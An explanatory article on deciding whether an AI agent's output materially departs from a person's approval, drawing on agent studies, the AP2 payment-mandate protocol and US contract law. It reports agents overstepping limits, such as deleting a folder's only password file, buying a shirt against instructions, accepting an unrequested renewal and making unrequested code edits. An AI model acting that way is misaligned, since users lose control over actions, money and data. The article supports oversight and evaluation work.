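# Deciding when an AI agent's output materially departs from what a person agreed to

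## The problem of comparing a delivery with an approval

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as opening web pages, editing files, sending messages and placing orders. People normally approve a plan, a purchase or a software specification before the agent starts. The agent then delivers an *artifact*, meaning the resulting document, code change, order or booking. The artifact almost never matches the approval exactly, so a person or program has to decide which differences are important.

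A *departure* is any difference between what the person approved and what the agent delivered or did. It is *material* if it is important enough to change what the person has to accept, pay for or live with. The *approval record* is the stored text or data that shows what the person approved. The *approved intent* also includes what the record leaves unsaid but a reasonable reader would understand. Courts have long decided similar disputes about builders and printers whose work differed from what the customer ordered. Attempts to automate the comparison are much more recent.

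### An order for conference programmes

An invented case shows most of the difficulties. A manager approves an order for 500 printed conference programmes on brand A recycled paper, with the sponsor's logo on the cover, for at most $1,200. An AI agent delivers 500 copies for $1,180, printed on brand B paper, which has an identical specification. The logo is missing from the cover, and one speaker's name is wrong. The agent also accepted a printer's form that adds automatic yearly renewal, and it deleted a folder of old drafts. The approval mentioned neither renewal nor the drafts.

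### Why exact matching fails

An approval leaves out many of the details that a delivery must contain. The manager's order fits in one sentence, but a printed programme also has a typeface, margins, a page order and a timetable layout, which nobody approved one by one. A check that compared the two and stopped any delivery with an unapproved detail would therefore stop every programme that a printer could produce.

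For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, each with a written brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a deliverable could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. They instead asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the deliverable as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it appears, because the best agent tested passed on only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who rejected nearly everything would agree about as often by chance.

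Software also involves many small choices. In the experiments in *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), coding agents chose among implementations that do the same job but differ in details such as naming, the casing of field names and error handling. With no earlier code to imitate, the agents followed strong defaults of their own. A person who approves a new feature has usually expressed no view on these details.

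Writing down every requirement in advance does not fully solve the problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied requests that omit essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent results remain possible. For example, a travel assistant's instructions might cover its task and tone but not whether it should mention visas or bad weather. Across three tasks and 60 plausible requirements, models reliably met an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases, but in only 22.9% when the requirement applied only in certain circumstances, as a visa reminder does. However, when requirements were added to the instructions, performance fell by as much as 19% as the list grew. The study tested GPT-4o and other models of its time, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Whatever the model, a complete list is also hard to write because people often discover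 that a requirement was essential only when something violates it.

An agent also doesn't reliably signal that a request left a choice open. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions, drawing ten programs for each task. On one set of short Python problems, all ten programs behaved identically for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks. On those tasks, someone who ran the agent several times to look for differences would have found none, and would have had no hint that the agent had made a choice.

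Looser matching, which tolerates small differences in the text and rejects large ones, fails for another reason. The amount of changed text is a bad proxy for the importance of the change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives the example of a recipe. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g alters one character and ruins the dish, while writing 0.2 kg for 200 g or shuffling the list of ingredients alters more text without changing the recipe.

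### Three steps in any check

A check that works has to establish what the person agreed to, list how the output differs from it, and decide which differences matter. People who compare two documents by eye tend to do all three at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which step caused a wrong verdict.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, built a test of 201 office tasks that keeps the steps apart. For each task they wrote down in advance which changes to emails, calendar entries and support tickets the user's request authorised. A program then collects the changes that the agent actually made and computes

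unauthorised changes = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

Here W is the set of changes the agent made, A_explicit is the set the user authorised, and A_implicit is a small allowance for bookkeeping. The backslash means "leaving out". The first step is to write A, and the second is to subtract it from W. The calculation shows whether a change fell outside the permission and whether outsiders could see it, but not how much harm it did. It doesn't use a language model, so anyone can reproduce the result. However, somebody has to write the full permission set for every task, which the manager with the conference programmes never did.

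When a language model writes the list of requirements instead, it can easily get the list wrong. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate websites through the screen. They found that models often invent "phantom criteria", requirements that the task never contained, and then mark the agent down for missing them. A model that writes the requirements and scores the work in the same pass also shapes the requirements to fit what the agent did. To prevent this, they had the model write the list from the task alone, before seeing the agent's work. A human reviewer who reads the approval after the delivery could plausibly make the same mistake.

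The third step is to judge whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This judgment relies on the assumption that most users forgive a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but not a warranty they never asked for. That assumption is sensible, but other checkers might draw the line elsewhere.

Two automated methods can compare meaning, which exact matching cannot do. The first checks for *entailment*. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first should accept the second. "The agent bought 500 programmes for $1,180" entails "the programmes cost no more than $1,200", although the wording and the numbers differ. The second statement does not entail the first, so the direction of the comparison matters. The other method uses a *model judge*, a language model instructed to assess another system's output. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation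 audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a judge read coding sessions and score, from 1 to 10, both how far the agent's actions went past the user's mandate and how serious their consequences were. Scoring these separately makes sense because a small overstep can do great damage.

### Five kinds of departure

An *omission* is the absence of something the person approved, such as the sponsor's logo. The printed programme doesn't show that anything is missing, so a check has to start from the approval record and look for each item. Even then, it will miss anything the person intended but that was never recorded, such as the visa reminder.

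In a *substitution*, the agent supplies something other than what the person approved. Brand B paper is an example. Rosset and colleagues describe a user who asks for a table through one restaurant booking site and gets it through another. They assume the user mainly wants the table and expect flexibility about the site "unless otherwise stated". But a user who names a site has arguably stated otherwise, and so has a manager who names a brand.

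An *addition* is something extra in the artifact. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a bug that changing one line would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks and data conversions that nobody had requested. Both this repair and the one-line fix passed all five tests. Such tests can detect a missing function but rarely detect an extra one. The renewal term is an addition to the manager's order, though someone who looked only at the booklets would not find it.

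*Corruption* is damage to content that should have stayed untouched. Unlike in substitution, the agent had nothing to supply because the content was already right. The wrong speaker's name is corruption if the manager's copy had the right one; otherwise it is an inherited mistake. The classification therefore depends on what the approval record contains. Laban and colleagues found that agents corrupt documents over long workflows, and the errors tend to be severe but sparse, which makes them easy to miss in a quick read.

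The last kind is a *side effect outside the artifact*, such as the deleted folder. Even careful inspection of the programmes would not reveal it, so a check needs a record of what the agent did as well as a copy of what it delivered. In office tasks tested by Tan and colleagues, an agent might answer a customer's email as asked and also comment on a linked internal ticket. Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure drops to 4.1% without the deliberately ambiguous requests, for which any change before a clarifying question counted as a violation. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have since had successors.

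Many side effects come from *overeager actions*, which go beyond what the person authorised while pursuing the person's own goal. Lim and Neo distinguish them from sabotage, where the agent works towards a goal that is not the user's. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports overeager actions in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model, and gives an example similar to the manager's lost drafts. A user asks for a tidy-up of a folder with five files. Three of the four agents shown delete an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The request was harmless and the agents did tidy the folder, but the user had not listed what was off-limits, and users rarely do.

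### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A *false acceptance* is a material departure that the check lets through, and a *false alarm* is an immaterial one that it stops. A check can eliminate false acceptances by stopping every delivery, or false alarms by passing every delivery, so a figure for one error means little without the other. The consequences also differ, since a false acceptance of the renewal term could lead to a bill next year, while a false alarm over a margin takes a minute of the manager's time.

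Automated checkers have often been too lenient. Rosset and colleagues report that WebVoyager, an earlier checker of web agents, passed at least 45% of the runs that people had marked as failures, and that WebJudge, another earlier checker, passed at least 22%. The rate for their own checker was close to zero on the same kind of work.

The model judge in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also accepted too much. It opened each freelance deliverable in real applications, inspected it as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept it. The developers tuned it until its acceptance rate on four older agents matched the human rate of about 3%. On GPT-5.5, which was not used in the tuning, it accepted 17.9% of deliverables, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted everything the humans did, nearly two thirds of its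 acceptances were wrong. It still ranked the agents in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing agents, but it is little help to a client deciding whether to approve a single deliverable.

False alarms get less attention, but they occur whenever a check measures the size of a change. Zhu and colleagues had people review 100 working repairs that changed far more code than the known minimal fix. Of the repairs the reviewers could judge, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits. The rest were valid alternative fixes, which a rule against all large edits would also have stopped.

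### Two legal questions

Contract law distinguishes a change to the terms from a shortfall in the work and sets very different thresholds for the two.

Under the law of *material alteration*, a court asks whether someone changed the terms. The rules for instruments such as cheques are strict. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 3-407* (2014), an alteration is material if it changes any party's contract "in any respect", including by adding to the signed writing or removing part of it. The newer wording in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 3-407* defines an alteration as an unauthorised change that purports to modify a party's obligation in any respect. An unauthorised change of one dollar to the amount on a cheque meets both definitions.

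Under the law of *substantial performance*, the court asks how far the work fell short of the contract's original terms. The New Jersey Courts' *Claims of Breach* (1998), a model jury instruction, treats any failure to follow the contract as a breach, deliberate or not. A party may still have substantially performed if a good-faith effort achieved the contract's essential purpose and gave the other side its fundamental benefits. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921, published by the New York Courts), a builder had installed pipe from manufacturers other than the one named in the contract. The trial judge excluded evidence the builder offered to show that the pipe was the same in quality, appearance, market value and cost. The appeal judges held that this evidence could have supported a finding that the defect was insignificant, and wrote that compensation will sometimes make up for an omission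 "both trivial and innocent".

A single altered figure on a cheque can be material while the wrong make of pipe in a building may not be, so a test that judges every difference on a single scale of size would get at least one of these wrong. In the manager's case, the question about the renewal form is whether the terms changed, because the approval was for one purchase and the form provides for one every year. The question about the paper, the logo and the speaker's name is whether the work falls short. The deleted folder fits neither question easily, because the order had no term about drafts.

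## Recording what the person agreed to

A check compares a delivery with a baseline, which is whatever the checker believes the person agreed to. Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict if the baseline is wrong.

Accurate records don't prevent this. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, a digital pass that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy stayed with the provider, so the retailer relied on an older and much broader permission than the one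 the user had just given.

### What a baseline may contain

*Express terms* are the details the person stated, such as the quantity, price limit and brand of paper. They are the easiest part to record, but the manager might have asked for the logo by phone and left it out of the written order. "At most $1,200" is ambiguous if delivery costs extra, and a list of speakers goes out of date when one of them cancels.

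Whether a difference matters often depends on the purpose of the order. Brand B serves just as well if the manager chose brand A because the conference needed recycled paper, but it is a serious mistake if brand A's manufacturer is sponsoring the conference. The one-sentence order is consistent with either reason. The purpose can also change while the terms stay the same, for example if the conference moves online and no longer needs printed programmes.

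In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an airline's offer that drops the checked bags. The agent has authority to make every payment, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that the record should include the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept, and the decisions the agent must bring back to them, such as any non-refundable booking.

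*Custom* is what the person usually does, or what people in the trade usually expect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives "order my regular grocery order every Sunday" as an example of implied authority, which leaves the agent some discretion over how to do the task. An agent without the household's earlier orders has to guess what the instruction means, and two different regular orders would make it ambiguous. Even a clear pattern stops being a reliable guide if someone in the household develops a nut allergy.

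*Unstated exclusions* are things the person would have forbidden if they had thought of them, such as deleting the old drafts. A general rule like "change nothing outside this order" would have ruled that out, but it leaves other cases unclear, such as whether the agent may open an account with the printer. Exclusions also go out of date. For example, a folder that was safe to clear in March may hold the only copy of a contract by June.

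*Later corrections* can change any of these, and people often word them vaguely. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages in which users corrected or clarified a coding agent's work. In 135 of them, the user pointed out a fault without saying what they wanted instead. A checker also has to track which version of the work each message refers to. Once the agent has followed the request "Make the title smaller", that request is out of date, and a checker that applies it to the new version will reject a title the user likes.

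An approval record should therefore keep the person's original words as well as any structured version that a program can check. Stuff recommends that the provider turn the request into enforceable limits, show them to the user for approval, and keep the original request. Anyone investigating a dispute can then check whether the limits matched the request.

### Signed mandates for purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, puts part of the baseline into a signed record. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards, said it would draw on AP2 in its own work on agent payments, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* listed version 0.2 as the latest in August 2026. Older descriptions, including Davis Wright Tremaine's,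 use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate, which version 0.2 dropped.

A mandate is a digitally signed record that authorises an agent to do something. The *Checkout Mandate* covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The *Payment Mandate* covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either mandate can be *closed*, which ties it to one final purchase, or *open*, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

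If the user is present, the agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs a statement of the goods and price. The agent then drafts two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on deterministic code without a language model. The user reads the mandates there and confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Each mandate contains a hash, a short value calculated from the exact text of the merchant's statement. If anyone changes the goods or the price afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the merchant has to reject the order.

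The user may instead want the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale. The agent must then repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user signs open mandates that contain the limits. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents both sets. The merchant checks the goods against the limits, and the payment companies check the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample in the documentation lasts one hour. An early expiry makes an agent less likely to act on an old permission, as happened with the shirt.

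A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key signed this exact content, but the user does not always control the key. In one arrangement, the agent's provider signs after the user consents, and the merchant trusts the provider to have obtained that consent. The signature is then weak evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider, because the provider produced it.

Once the signatures and hashes are verified, AP2 treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. The mandates may still not match what the user wanted, because the agent drafts them and the specification does not say how the agent should work out what the user wants. If the manager asks for brand A and the agent drafts a mandate for brand B, the manager may approve it in a hurry, and the record will show a signed approval of brand B. The sample mandates contain product codes and limits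 but not the user's own words, so a reviewer could not find the mistake from the mandate alone.

The limits also cover only some of what people care about. Version 0.2 defines ten types, including permitted merchants, acceptable items, a price range and a total budget. One type restricts how often the agent can reuse a payment mandate, but none checks the terms in a merchant's form, so none would catch the printer's yearly renewal. Developers can add types if they supply an exact procedure for deciding whether a purchase complies, which is easy for "refundable" but hard for "convenient for the beach".

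The protocol's designers mainly wanted to cap the damage from a bad purchase. They assume attackers can manipulate any language model through the text it reads, so they don't rely on the agent's judgment. A retailer that required a mandate would have refused to sell the shirt because the user hadn't signed anything allowing a purchase, but the distant hotel would probably satisfy every limit.

Other rules on records have the same gap. Visa requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect it, and preserve transaction records, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). A provider that complies may still face a claim that the agent exceeded its authority. AP2's specification does not cover how such disputes are resolved, including who pays. In the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require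 agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved, according to Stuff.

### Stating what the agent may do

A payment mandate limits a purchase, but an agent with access to a computer can also delete files, read passwords and change settings. In their May 2026 study of overeager coding agents, Qu and colleagues tested whether a statement of scope in the request prevents this. They wrote 500 scenarios, each with a harmless request that an agent could complete without overstepping, and carried out about 7,500 runs. They used four agent products (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and six language models, although not in every combination. Their definition of an overeager action is

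Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (ΔΣ_write ≠ ∅ ∨ ΔΣ_read ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅)

Here op is an action, and A is the set of actions the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. ΔΣ_write is whatever the action changed, ΔΣ_read is whatever it read, and R_sensitive is a list of sensitive places the researchers fixed in advance. An action is overeager if the request does not authorise it and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. The office test by Tan and colleagues counted only changes, but this definition also covers an agent that searches the user's command history for a password. The definition excludes plans the agent never carried out.

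The researchers wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one contained a "Scope of consent" passage. They first compared the versions on 76 hand-picked pilot scenarios in Claude Code. Removing the passage raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the number of files and other features. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios without a statement of scope and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. Chance could easily produce that difference of 2.6 percentage points. The pilot was also unstable. A second version of the MiniMax test without the passage gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The jump from 0.0% to 17.1% is best read as an upper limit on what a scope statement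 might achieve in scenarios especially likely to make agents overstep, which is roughly how the researchers describe it.

A scope statement is still worth writing because it takes only a sentence or two. It also makes departures easier to judge when the agent ignores it. In one run with an explicit boundary, an agent cleaning up a folder deleted a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the user needed for compliance. Because the boundary was explicit, nobody has to debate what the user would have wanted. The statement was a nuisance for the researchers, who wanted to test whether the agent could infer the boundary, but a person placing an order has no reason to test that.

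In the main set, the product made a larger difference than the scope statement did. The table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models that all four products ran.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

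Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to the way it asks the user before continuing. But they switched off confirmation prompts for the tests, including those in OpenHands, so the cause is unclear. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than the others, so its low rates didn't come from doing less.

Fixed rules decided whether each run was overeager. To test the rules, two people reviewed 50 runs and agreed on 88% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73. That figure may be slightly high because both reviewers could see the rules' verdict. They flagged 15 and 19 runs, while the rules flagged 25. The six runs that only the rules flagged all came from one type of scenario, in which an empty file record could trigger a rule. Apart from that fault, the reviewers' boundary matched the rules', but only after the researchers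 had spelled out the boundary for every scenario.

### Learning requirements from corrections

Most people will not spell out their boundaries like that, but they complain when something is wrong. LiveAsset, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, builds a baseline from those complaints. It reads each correction together with the work before and after it. In one example, a user reviewing a script about a hair styler asks how the product helps on busy mornings. The next draft explains that drying and styling at once saves a step, so the system infers that reviews should connect features to the user's routine. The user then objects to an invented claim about minutes saved, and the system adds a requirement to leave the time blank unless the user has measured it. It keeps the earlier requirement, which the new correction does not contradict.

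For later tasks, a language model marks each relevant requirement as met, unmet or not applicable. If any is unmet, the agent revises its work and the model checks everything again, since fixing one problem can cause another. The "not applicable" label prevents false alarms, such as when a review makes no timing claims and so cannot break a rule about them. But it also lets faulty work pass if the model wrongly decides that a requirement does not apply. The check runs before the user receives the reply but after the agent's actions have taken effect, so it would come too late to save the manager's drafts.

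Simulated users corrected an agent's work, and the researchers then gave the agent the same tasks again from the start. The table shows the share of the revealed requirements that the agent satisfied when running on GPT-6 Luna.

| What the agent received | Research and reports | Shopping and travel advice | Ordering and booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier | 21.8% | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| The full earlier conversations | 80.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% |
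| LiveAsset's requirements and checks | 92.5% | 95.4% | 89.8% |

Most of the improvement came from having the corrections at all. The full conversations did better than LiveAsset on some measures. In shopping and travel advice, agents completed 92.9% of tasks with the full conversations and 85.7% with LiveAsset. On new but related office tasks, LiveAsset scored slightly higher than the full conversations with GPT-6 Luna (0.956 against 0.933) but clearly lower with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (0.866 against 0.957).

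LiveAsset stores an explanation of when and why each requirement matters. Removing these explanations lowered satisfaction by 3.4 to 13.7 percentage points, which supports recording a person's purpose as well as their terms. In 20 research tasks examined more closely, the check still passed 4 of 40 deliveries with GPT-6 Luna and 6 of 38 with DeepSeek that left a requirement unmet. The agent fixed 18 of the 19 faults the check found, so the main weakness was detection. Real users would probably be harder to satisfy than the simulated ones, who could see the scoring criteria and based their corrections on them.

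### Later approval and silence

A later "yes, go ahead" also changes the baseline, but only for what the person knew when they said it. Suppose the agent tells the manager that brand A is out of stock and proposes brand B for $1,180. If the manager agrees, brand B becomes part of the approved intent, and a check that still requires brand A will raise a false alarm. The agent's message did not mention the yearly renewal, so the manager has not approved the renewal.

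Under AP2, a merchant that cannot tell whether an open mandate covers a purchase can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact checkout. The new signature covers only that checkout. A "yes" typed into a chat is harder to interpret because it might answer one question in the agent's message or all of them, and it might apply to this order or to every order from now on. The approval record should therefore include the agent's exact proposal, the answer, who gave it, and when.

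A person who agrees to something after the agent has done it is accepting the result, not giving the agent permission to act. If the manager decides on Thursday that losing the drafts is fine, nobody has to restore them, but a developer measuring how often the agent oversteps should still count Tuesday's deletion. The developer can only do this if the record keeps the earlier baseline instead of overwriting it.

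Failing to object is much weaker evidence of agreement than saying yes. A manager who doesn't reply may have agreed, or may never have opened the message. Likewise, someone who complains about a missing logo has not accepted an incorrect speaker name, and may not have noticed it yet. The simulated users in the LiveAsset tests usually raise one problem or a few related ones at a time and return to the others later.

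An agent might write "I'll use brand B unless you object by noon" and get no reply. Under contract law, silence about added terms has a legal effect in some circumstances, but whoever checks the output should not assume that one of them applies. Recording "no reply" and leaving the baseline unchanged is safer, though it will delay some harmless substitutions. A manager who finds the delays annoying can agree beforehand that silence counts as consent for small changes, such as the brand of paper, and the approval record should then include that agreement as an express term.

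## Changes to agreed terms: the law of material alteration

Whether the printer's renewal clause is a *material alteration*, a change significant enough to have legal effect, depends on which law applies. Under the rules for cheques, any unauthorised change to the amount is material, while EU rules on public contracts allow some changes worth nearly 15% of the price. Depending on the rule, a material change may be excluded from the contract, prevent a contract from forming, or release someone from a debt.

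### Cheques and other signed writings

A negotiable instrument is a signed promise or order to pay money, such as a cheque, that one holder can pass to another. In the US, section 3-407 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that states enact with their own variations, covers changes to these documents. The New York State Senate's *Alteration* has the older wording, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-407* has the revised wording. Both use the strict "in any respect" threshold, but the revised version drops the word "material" and puts the threshold in its definition of "alteration". Correcting a misspelt street name would be an immaterial alteration under the older version and no alteration under the revised one.

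The older wording is still in force in New York. A major update to the state's commercial code took effect on June 3, 2026, but it kept New York's unusual versions of the articles on instruments and bank deposits, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026). The act, published by the New York State Senate, amends three sections of Article 3 but not section 3-407. The Northern Mariana Islands' code also has the older wording, in its section on *Alteration*.

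Under both versions, only a fraudulent alteration discharges a party, or releases them from their obligation. Suppose the holder of a $100 cheque changes the amount to $900. The signer owes that holder nothing if the change was meant to cheat the signer, but still owes $100 if it was an honest mistake. Even after a fraud, someone who later pays for the cheque in good faith, without knowing about the change, can collect the original $100.

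Clark, in *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts*, explains that under earlier law an intentional material change by one party discharged the contract even if it harmed nobody, a severe penalty meant to deter tampering. Page, in *The Law Of Contracts*, writes that the rule also covered innocent changes and changes in the other party's favour. Modern statutes kept the low threshold but made the consequence much milder.

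That combination suits an automated check. If the check only restores the original terms, it can flag every change to what the person owes or receives without judging how serious the change is. For the manager's order, it would strike out the renewal and resubmit the rest. This requires a saved copy of the original terms and a printer willing to accept them, and the check has to act before the agent commits to the new terms. It would not help with the deleted drafts, because restoring the terms cannot recover them.

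The check must still distinguish a change of obligation from a change of wording. Page recommends comparing the document's legal effect before and after the change, and warns against relying on earlier rulings about similar-looking edits. Chest of Books' *Immaterial Alterations Body Of Instrument And Memoranda* treats adding an interest rate to a contract that had none as immaterial if the law would have applied the same rate anyway. A program that only compared the two texts would probably flag this addition as material by mistake, because it would not account for the rate set by law.

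Section 3-407 also covers blanks filled in without authority. New York's version allows enforcement of an incomplete instrument "according to the authority given", so a court has to find out what the signer permitted. However, a later holder who took the completed document in good faith and without notice can enforce it as completed. Public.Law's *Altered Warehouse Receipts* describes a similar rule for warehouse receipts. A good-faith buyer may treat an unauthorised entry in a blank as authorised, but any other unauthorised change leaves the original terms in force. In both cases, the person who left the blank bears more of the risk than an innocent outsider. Someone who lets an agent fill in the details of a purchase takes a comparable risk, so there is good reason to set limits on each detail left open.

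The usual reference for written contracts in general is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of American contract law. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 286, a person's duty ends if the party owed that duty alters the written contract in a way that is both fraudulent and material. The rule applies only if the document is the parties' final statement of their terms or is one that the law requires for that kind of contract.

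An alteration is material under section 286 if it would do either of two things, supposing it were effective:

- change any party's legal relations with the person who made the alteration, for better or worse
- harm a party's legal relations with someone else.

The renewal clause would meet the first test if the printer had added it to a signed order, because the customer would owe the printer more. If the printer had not acted fraudulently, the customer's duty under the original order would continue. Section 241 of the same Restatement also uses the word "material", but to describe a failure to perform.

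### Added terms in a sale

Contract law once required an acceptance to match the offer almost exactly. Under the Restatement rules collected in *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017), an acceptance must comply with the offer, and a reply that depends on agreement to new terms is a counter-offer. The strict version is the *mirror-image rule*, under which any difference prevents acceptance.

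*The Limits of Limiting Liability in the Battle of the Forms* (Marks, 2006) describes a 1915 New York case in which a buyer ordered twelve tons of rubber at $2.42 a pound. The buyer's letter matched the seller's except that it required the seller to acknowledge the order promptly. The court held that this made the letter a counter-offer, which the seller had never accepted, so there was no contract. The buyer actually backed out because the market had moved and the deal had become unprofitable.

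The mirror-image rule also favored whoever sent the last form. If the parties went ahead despite the mismatch, courts treated performance as acceptance of the most recent counter-offer. That was often the seller's confirmation, which included pages of small print that no one on the buyer's side had read.

UCC section 2-207 replaced this approach for sales of goods. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* (2014), a definite acceptance counts as an acceptance even if it contains additional terms, unless the sender makes it conditional on agreement to them. The additional terms are only proposals, but between merchants they become part of the contract unless the offer limited acceptance to its own terms, the other side objects within a reasonable time, or the new terms "materially alter" the contract.

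The official comments, published with the section by the D.C. Council, explain that a clause is material if adding it without the other party's express awareness would cause surprise or hardship. They give examples on both sides of the line:

| Subject | Normally material (comment 4) | Normally not material (comment 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | A deadline much shorter than is customary or reasonable | A reasonable deadline within customary limits |
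| Late payment | A right for the seller to cancel if the buyer misses any invoice | Interest on overdue invoices, within the range of trade practice |
| Shortfalls and defects | A guarantee of 90% or 100% delivery where the trade allows more leeway | A limit on rejecting goods for defects within customary tolerances |
| Seller's responsibility | Removal of a standard warranty | A slight extension of the seller's excuse for events beyond its control |

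The same subjects appear in both columns. A check that looked for the words "complaints" or "late payment" would find the relevant clauses, but classifying them also requires knowing what is normal in the trade and how far each clause departs from it. *Dueling, Dickering, and Delivering* (Raphelson and Quasarano, 2014), a guide to manufacturing contracts in Michigan, points out that the comments do not have the force of law but that courts use them as aids to interpretation.

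Courts are stricter about terms the parties negotiated, known as "dickered terms". Raphelson and Quasarano report that the Michigan Court of Appeals still applies the mirror-image rule to these, so a reply that changes one probably isn't an acceptance. An automated check could likewise require an exact match for whatever the manager specifically asked for, such as 500 copies and brand A paper, and apply the surprise test to small print the manager never discussed.

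The law is less clear when a reply contradicts a term instead of adding one. The uniform text mentions only "additional" terms where it admits them to the contract, although comment 3 refers to "additional or different" terms. Courts and commentators disagree about whether the omission of "different" was deliberate. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* settles the question for that state by including both. A designer of an automated check must make a similar choice, and contradictions deserve stricter treatment than additions because the person has already expressed a view on the term.

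### When silence admits a term

Under Section 2-207, a minor added term between merchants becomes part of the contract if nobody objects in time. Comment 6 describes this as "fair and commercially sound". Under the general rules in Davis's collection, by contrast, failing to answer an offer counts as acceptance only in limited cases, such as when earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect an objection.

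The rule makes sense for businesses that exchange forms constantly. They know the forms contain extra terms, they can object in a line or two, and negotiating every clause about overdue invoices would be costly. Material terms stay out of the contract even if the recipient says nothing, so a business that doesn't read the form risks being bound only by clauses that should not surprise it.

A consumer has less reason to expect new terms after placing an order and less practice in finding them. If either party isn't a merchant, an added term is only a proposal and doesn't become part of the contract unless the other side expressly agrees. Marks gives the example of a lamp bought online as a Christmas present, where the emailed receipt limited the seller's liability to the price of the lamp. The example raises the question of whether a merchant who stayed silent would have been bound by that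 clause.

Under the UCC's definition, a person can count as a merchant by employing "an agent or broker or other intermediary" whose occupation implies knowledge of the goods or of business practice. This plainly covers a consumer's professional buyer, but it is much less clear that it covers an AI agent, which has no occupation in the ordinary sense. If a court decided that it did, consumers who shop through an AI agent could lose the protection they have when they shop for themselves.

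A developer can avoid relying on the answer by treating every user as a consumer, except those who have agreed in advance that silence counts as consent to minor terms.

### Three approaches to limits on liability

A seller's form often limits what the seller must pay if something goes wrong. For example, it may exclude *consequential damages*, which are losses that follow from the breach, such as profits the buyer would have made with the goods. Comment 5 allows reasonable limits on remedies, but losing a major remedy can look like the hardship described in comment 4. Marks finds that courts have treated these clauses in three ways.

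Some courts always treat such clauses as material. In *Winter Panel v. Reichhold Chemicals*, a manufacturer of insulated panels bought foam ingredients and later had to repair and replace panels that warped. The supplier's invoices excluded consequential damages. The court held that a term that shifts commercial risk in this way is always significant, even if it is common in the trade.

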